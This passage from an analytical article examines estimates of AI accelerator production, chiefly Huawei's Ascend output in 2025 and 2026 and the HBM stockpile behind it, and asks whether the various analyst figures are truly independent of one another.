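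The large gap was useful evidence that at least one method was badly wrong, because the wafer forecast did not depend on how many chips were in Indiana or what share of them Anthropic used. But one success does not prove that packaging forecasts are generally better. JP Morgan's early forecast for the H100 appears to have been much too high, and Morgan Stanley made its Trainium2 forecast before most of the year's chips had been made. Amazon's wording is also ambiguous, because "landed" could mean delivered or already running. Epoch AI suggests that this ambiguity and the date of the announcement could add an error of about 10 per cent.

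Comparing the estimate with the supply ceiling would not have revealed the mistake. The original estimate was that Amazon shipped 2 million Trainium2s in 2025, and the corrected figure is about 1.09 million. Using the higher number in the component model would have raised the four designers' estimated use of CoWoS capacity from 87 to about 93 per cent, and of HBM from 90 to about 95 per cent. Both totals would have seemed reasonable. Amazon's share of HBM would have been about 11 per cent instead of 6, and TrendForce's figure of 8 per cent lies between the two.

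Epoch AI switched to Amazon's total before launching the component model, so the comparison with TrendForce no longer tests the data-centre method. The remaining gap between 6 and 8 per cent probably has other causes, such as the price of Amazon's memory, the timing of its purchases, or stocks held by its manufacturing partners.

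## How independent are the estimates for Huawei?

Huawei does not publish how many Ascend chips it makes, and its accounts do not list Ascend revenue separately, so outsiders cannot estimate the number by dividing revenue by price. Analysts instead estimate production from the supply of logic dies or memory, or from what people in the industry say about Huawei's plans. Many of their totals are derived from a few figures from SemiAnalysis or from Huawei itself.

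### Estimates for 2025

Huawei's main AI chips in 2025 were the Ascend 910B, which has one logic die and 64 gigabytes of HBM, and the 910C, which has two dies and 128 gigabytes. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) gives SemiAnalysis' estimate. Epoch AI lists a lower estimate from the research firm Bernstein. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a September 2025 Bloomberg story carried by Gulf News, gives figures from people familiar with Huawei's plans. The lowest estimate came from the US Commerce Department.

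| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | All Ascends | Logic dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 1.46 million |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 1.05 million |
| Bloomberg | not given | about 300,000 | not given | up to 1 million |
| Commerce Department | not given | not given | 200,000 or fewer | not given |

Bloomberg's figure looks far below Bernstein's only because it leaves out the 910B. The 300,000 910Cs in Bloomberg's figure would use 600,000 of Huawei's one million dies. If Huawei put the other 400,000 into 910Bs, it would make 700,000 chips, the same as Bernstein's total. But the one million includes dies in stock and Huawei's own forecasts of yield, so it is not a record of output.

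SemiAnalysis' chip total is 15 per cent higher than Bernstein's, but its chips would need 39 per cent more dies and 39 per cent more memory, because more of them are 910Cs.

The Commerce Department's figure dates from June 12, 2025, when Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler spoke at a congressional hearing. He was responding to lawmakers' concerns that China was gaining ground, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* quotes the statement that Huawei's "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000".

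Epoch AI suggests that this figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. Taken literally, that would be too narrow, because such chips would have been rare in 2025, when Chinese firms made very little HBM. The figure makes more sense as a count of chips whose dies came from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, wherever their memory came from.

Patel and colleagues think 200,000 is far too low even for SMIC. They estimate SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and argue that a single-digit percentage of it could produce more than a million Ascend dies. A rough calculation supports this. About 80 dies of the 910C's size fit on a wafer. If 40 per cent of them worked (an illustrative figure), a million good dies a year would take about 2,600 wafers a month, or about 6 per cent of that capacity.

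But 200,000 910Cs would take just over 2 per cent. The two sides therefore disagree about a few per cent of SMIC's production, which outsiders cannot observe. Patel and colleagues also say SMIC gave Ascend a fairly small share of its lines because smaller phone chips made better business sense.

Epoch AI adopted estimates of about 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs for 2025. It preferred SemiAnalysis' figure for the 910C because of the firm's expertise and more detailed work, so its total of 800,000 does not independently confirm SemiAnalysis' 805,000. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* used the same 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive assumption and called it "double the highest public estimates". That description fits neither SemiAnalysis' estimate nor Bernstein's.

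The market research firm IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market*. This is within 1 per cent of SemiAnalysis' figure, but IDC may have counted a wider range of products. It put Nvidia's shipments in China at 2.2 million cards, although Nvidia sold only about 400,000 H20s in the quarter to April 2025, before export rules stopped most sales. IDC's Nvidia total therefore probably includes weaker cards, or cards that reached China by other routes, and its Huawei total may also include weaker chips.

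Revenue provides a rough check on the estimates without using data on dies or memory. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* puts Huawei's 2025 revenue from AI processors at $7.5 billion. That is $9,300 per chip if Huawei sold 805,000, $10,700 if it sold 700,000, and $37,500 if it sold 200,000. Huawei's newer chips reportedly cost $7,000 to $10,000, so the last price is implausible unless the revenue includes complete computing systems. The revenue figure is therefore more consistent with the higher estimates, but it is too rough to distinguish between those of SemiAnalysis and Bernstein.

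### The TSMC dies and the 13 million stacks

SemiAnalysis' count starts from two stocks of foreign parts. The first is TSMC dies, which Huawei obtained by buying about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo, despite US sanctions. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) says TSMC supplied 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Those chips would use exactly 2.9 million dies, so the calculation allows for no losses in packaging.

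The die stock is too large to confirm SemiAnalysis's chip count. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, including about 50,000 910Cs. These chips and the 805,000 for 2025 contain about 2.0 million dies in total. At a packaging yield of 80 per cent, Huawei would have needed 2.5 million dies, so the TSMC dies alone could have covered both years.

SMIC's output adds to the surplus. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. They also wrote that Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascends that year if it had enough memory for every die, but did not explain why this figure is lower than the first total. Both figures are well above 805,000 because they believed HBM, not logic, was limiting Huawei's production.

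Teardowns support part of this account. SemiAnalysis reports that the US government, TechInsights and others examined 910Bs and 910Cs and found TSMC dies in every one. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that found TSMC dies and HBM from Samsung or SK Hynix. This physical evidence doesn't depend on any analyst's model, but it shows where the parts came from rather than how many chips Huawei made. Even if ten chips picked at random all had TSMC dies, SMIC could still have supplied up to about a quarter of production (at 95 per cent confidence). Chips examined by April 2025 also can't be used to tell what SMIC made later.

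The second stock is memory. Patel and colleagues estimated that Samsung had directly supplied China with 11.4 million stacks of HBM, and that other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million. Each 910C uses eight stacks of 16 gigabytes, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million chips.

That figure also assumes that no packages fail. At an 80 per cent yield, the stacks would make 1.3 million 910Cs. The number falls again if other Chinese chip designers received some of the memory. SemiAnalysis attributed all 13 million stacks to Huawei in April 2025, but wrote in September that China had procured them. If Huawei received 80 per cent of the stacks, it could have made 1.04 million 910Cs at the same yield.

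### How much memory was left for 2026?

Epoch AI used the 13 million stacks to estimate how many more 910Cs Huawei could make in 2026. It assumed Huawei received 80 per cent of the stacks, then subtracted the memory in chips Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory in the stockpile | 13 million × 16 GB | 208.0 million GB |
| Huawei's share | 80 per cent | 166.4 million GB |
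| Memory in 910Bs already made | 300,000 × 64 GB | 19.2 million GB |
| Memory in 910Cs already made | 610,000 × 128 GB | 78.1 million GB |
| Memory used, including failed packages | 97.3 million ÷ 0.8 | 121.6 million GB |
| Memory left | 166.4 − 121.6 | 44.8 million GB |
| 910Cs that it would support | 44.8 million × 0.8 ÷ 128 GB | 280,000 |

For any packaging yield y, the number of remaining 910Cs, in millions, is:

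(166.4 × y − 97.28) / 128

The stockpile would support about 150,000 more chips at a yield of 70 per cent and about 410,000 at 90 per cent. Because this estimate is a small difference between two large numbers, raising the yield from 80 to 88 per cent increases it by 37 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary memory count. If the yield were below about 58 per cent, the estimate would be negative, which would mean Huawei could not have made the chips already subtracted.

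Huawei's share of the stacks matters just as much, because the formula multiplies it by the yield. A 70 per cent share gives 150,000 chips and a 90 per cent share gives 410,000. If Huawei had received every stack, as the April article implies, the remainder would be 540,000.

The calculation also depends on an earlier chip count, because every additional 910C that Huawei made in 2025 leaves memory for one fewer in 2026. The next table replaces Epoch AI's 2025 estimate with the other estimates. Epoch AI deducts 100,000 more 910Bs and 10,000 more 910Cs than it estimates for 2025, presumably for late 2024, and every row keeps these extra deductions.

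| 2025 output taken from | 910Bs | 910Cs | 910Cs left for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 251,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 280,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 455,000 |
| Bloomberg, with spare dies used for 910Bs | 400,000 | 300,000 | 480,000 |

The estimates with the fewest 910Cs in 2025 therefore leave the most of the stockpile for 2026. An analyst who overestimated 2025 would underestimate 2026, and the two errors would partly cancel in a total for both years. That makes the stockpile better evidence for the combined total than for either year alone.

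The result also depends on the starting date. The 13 million stacks include the 7 million that Samsung rushed to China in December 2024 and many that arrived earlier, which Huawei could have used in chips it shipped during 2024. If all of SemiAnalysis' estimated output for 2024 and 2025 used these stacks, the remaining memory would be enough for only about 30,000 910Cs. This is closer to SemiAnalysis' own view, since Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025.

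The estimates of the stockpile and of the past output subtracted from it are not independent either. SemiAnalysis believed that memory limited Huawei's output in 2025, so its estimate of that output probably depends partly on its estimate of the stockpile. If the true stockpile was 10 per cent smaller, at 11.7 million stacks, and past output was unchanged, the remainder would fall from 280,000 chips to 176,000. But SemiAnalysis might then have given a lower figure for 2025 output as well, in which case the remainder would fall by less.

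### The parts of Epoch AI's 2026 estimate

Epoch AI's median estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026 relies partly on memory from the stockpile. The table gives the main evidence for each part and separates the 910Cs that depend on smuggling from those that depend only on the stockpile.

| Part of the estimate | Chips | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Reports of Huawei's plans |
| 910C, from the stockpile | 280,000 | SemiAnalysis' 13 million stacks, less past output |
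| 910C, from memory saved by smuggling in 2025 | 150,000 | Revenue of two distributors |
| 950DT, from smuggled HBM | 80,000 | Revenue of two distributors |
| 950DT, from Chinese HBM | 240,000 | SemiAnalysis' estimates of memory wafers |

SemiAnalysis therefore supplied the starting figures for at least 520,000 of the 750,000 chips that Epoch AI estimated from HBM. Epoch AI does not include the 2.9 million TSMC dies directly in the sum, because it treats memory as the limit on production.

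SemiAnalysis had also alleged that the two distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, were sending HBM to China attached to cheap logic dies, from which buyers could easily remove it. Epoch AI counted the companies' revenue above a baseline as sales of smuggled memory, divided it by $15 per gigabyte and assigned 80 per cent of the resulting quantity to Huawei. At an 80 per cent packaging yield, about $450 million of such revenue in 2025 would imply enough memory for 150,000 910Cs. Epoch AI calls the estimate "highly speculative".

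One reason for doubt is that by September 2025 SemiAnalysis believed this trade had stopped, although it thought other routes might exist. Another is that it had described the memory as HBM2E, an older type, whereas Epoch AI assumes HBM3 or HBM3E, the newer kind that the 950DT needs. If the memory smuggled in 2026 was HBM2E, the same amount would make about 60,000 910Cs instead of 80,000 950DTs.

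Some smuggling continued. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report by *The Information* that HBM was entering China inside decoy processors and through Hong Kong, and that Huawei had told some clients to find their own memory. A count based on Huawei's purchases would miss any chips made with memory that clients supplied.

The Chinese HBM is also uncertain. The 240,000 950DTs need four stacks each, which comes to about 1.2 million stacks at an 80 per cent packaging yield. In late November, *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume. But it also reported that Huawei was shipping its own HBM, and didn't name the source. Without any Chinese HBM, Epoch AI's total would be 1.26 million.

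Epoch AI used SemiAnalysis' wafer estimates to reach its figure of 240,000 chips, so an earlier SemiAnalysis forecast by Patel and colleagues does not confirm it, although the two are close. Patel and colleagues expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's chips would contain only 60 to 72 per cent as much memory in total, because it assumes a version of the 950DT with 96 gigabytes, a quarter less than a 910C.

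### Does the *Wall Street Journal* confirm the 1.5 million?

Epoch AI writes that its estimate "aligns closely" with a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. But half of Epoch AI's total also comes from Huawei's expectations.

The figure of 750,000 950PRs appeared in a March 2026 Reuters story, published by BNN Bloomberg as *Huawei's new AI chip finds favour with ByteDance, Alibaba* (2026). Two unnamed people said Huawei planned to ship about that many during the year. Tom's Hardware later repeated the figure, and Epoch AI took it from Tom's Hardware. If the *Journal*'s 1.5 million includes the same planned 950PRs, their presence in both totals is not evidence that either total is right. If Huawei ships only 500,000 of them, both totals would still match, but each would be 250,000 too high.

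Removing the 950PRs from both totals leaves 750,000 chips in each. Epoch AI's 750,000 comes from its memory calculations, so this is the part that can be checked against the *Journal*'s report. Including the 950PRs, the half that both totals share, makes any error in those calculations look smaller. If the calculations were 20 per cent too high, Epoch AI's full total would be only 10 per cent too high.

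Different assumptions would also have given quite different answers. Epoch AI's total would be 1.14 million with a 70 per cent yield for the stockpile and no smuggled memory, and 1.63 million with a 90 per cent yield and all of the assumed smuggling. The exact match is therefore partly luck, or partly a result of which assumptions Epoch AI chose. Nothing indicates that Epoch AI adjusted its assumptions to reach 1.5 million, but the match is weak evidence for any one assumption.

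Huawei's plan may have been optimistic. Reuters' sources expected mass production of the 950PR to begin in April and full shipments in the second half of the year. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from starting the wafer to finishing the package. At that rate, SMIC had to start the wafers for all 750,000 chips by about the end of April for the chips to be finished by the end of the year.

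Epoch AI seems to have good reason to leave the 950PR out of its HBM count. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM, and Reuters' sources described it as traditional DDR memory. If it were HBM, 750,000 of these chips would need 96 million gigabytes, more than four times as much as the 240,000 units of the 950DT contain.

Other figures for 2026 measure different things:

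| Source | Figure for 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | under 1 million | Ascends, without more foreign HBM |
| Bloomberg, September 2025 | up to 1.6 million | Dies, enough for 700,000 chips |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 2 million | Deliberately aggressive assumption |
| Reuters, March 2026 | 750,000 | Planned 950PRs only |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 1.5 million | Ascends that Huawei expected to ship |
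| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | Estimated production |

Bloomberg's sources said that Huawei planned 600,000 910Cs, with two dies each, and 100,000 of a new chip with four. That is 1.6 million dies but only 700,000 chips. TrendForce, relaying *EE Times China*, gave the figure as 1.6 million "units", which could easily be mistaken for another confirmation of Epoch AI's 1.5 million, even though the plan was for fewer than half as many chips. The Japan Times also carried the Bloomberg story, so a reader could find the same plan in three places.

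The Huawei plan that Bloomberg reported is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of the HBM stockpile. At an 80 per cent yield, 600,000 910Cs would need 6 million HBM stacks, but Epoch AI's calculation leaves only 2.8 million. The gap is smaller with Bloomberg's lower figure for 2025 output, which would leave enough stacks for about 480,000 910Cs. Huawei may also have changed its plans when it introduced a chip that did not need HBM.

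Revenue can again serve as a check. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, or $8,000 for each of 1.5 million chips. Reuters' sources gave prices of about $6,900 for the 950PR and 70,000 yuan, or roughly $9,700, for a version with HBM. At those prices, Epoch AI's 950PRs and 950DTs would bring in $8.3 billion. The remaining $3.7 billion comes to about $8,700 for each 910C, which is plausible given the average of $9,300 in 2025.

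Epoch AI, however, assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT. That would leave only about $1,000 for each 910C, so the price, the number of 950DTs or the revenue figure must be wrong. Even the version in which the figures agree is not an independent test, because the $12 billion in revenue is another of Huawei's own expectations, based on orders it had already received.
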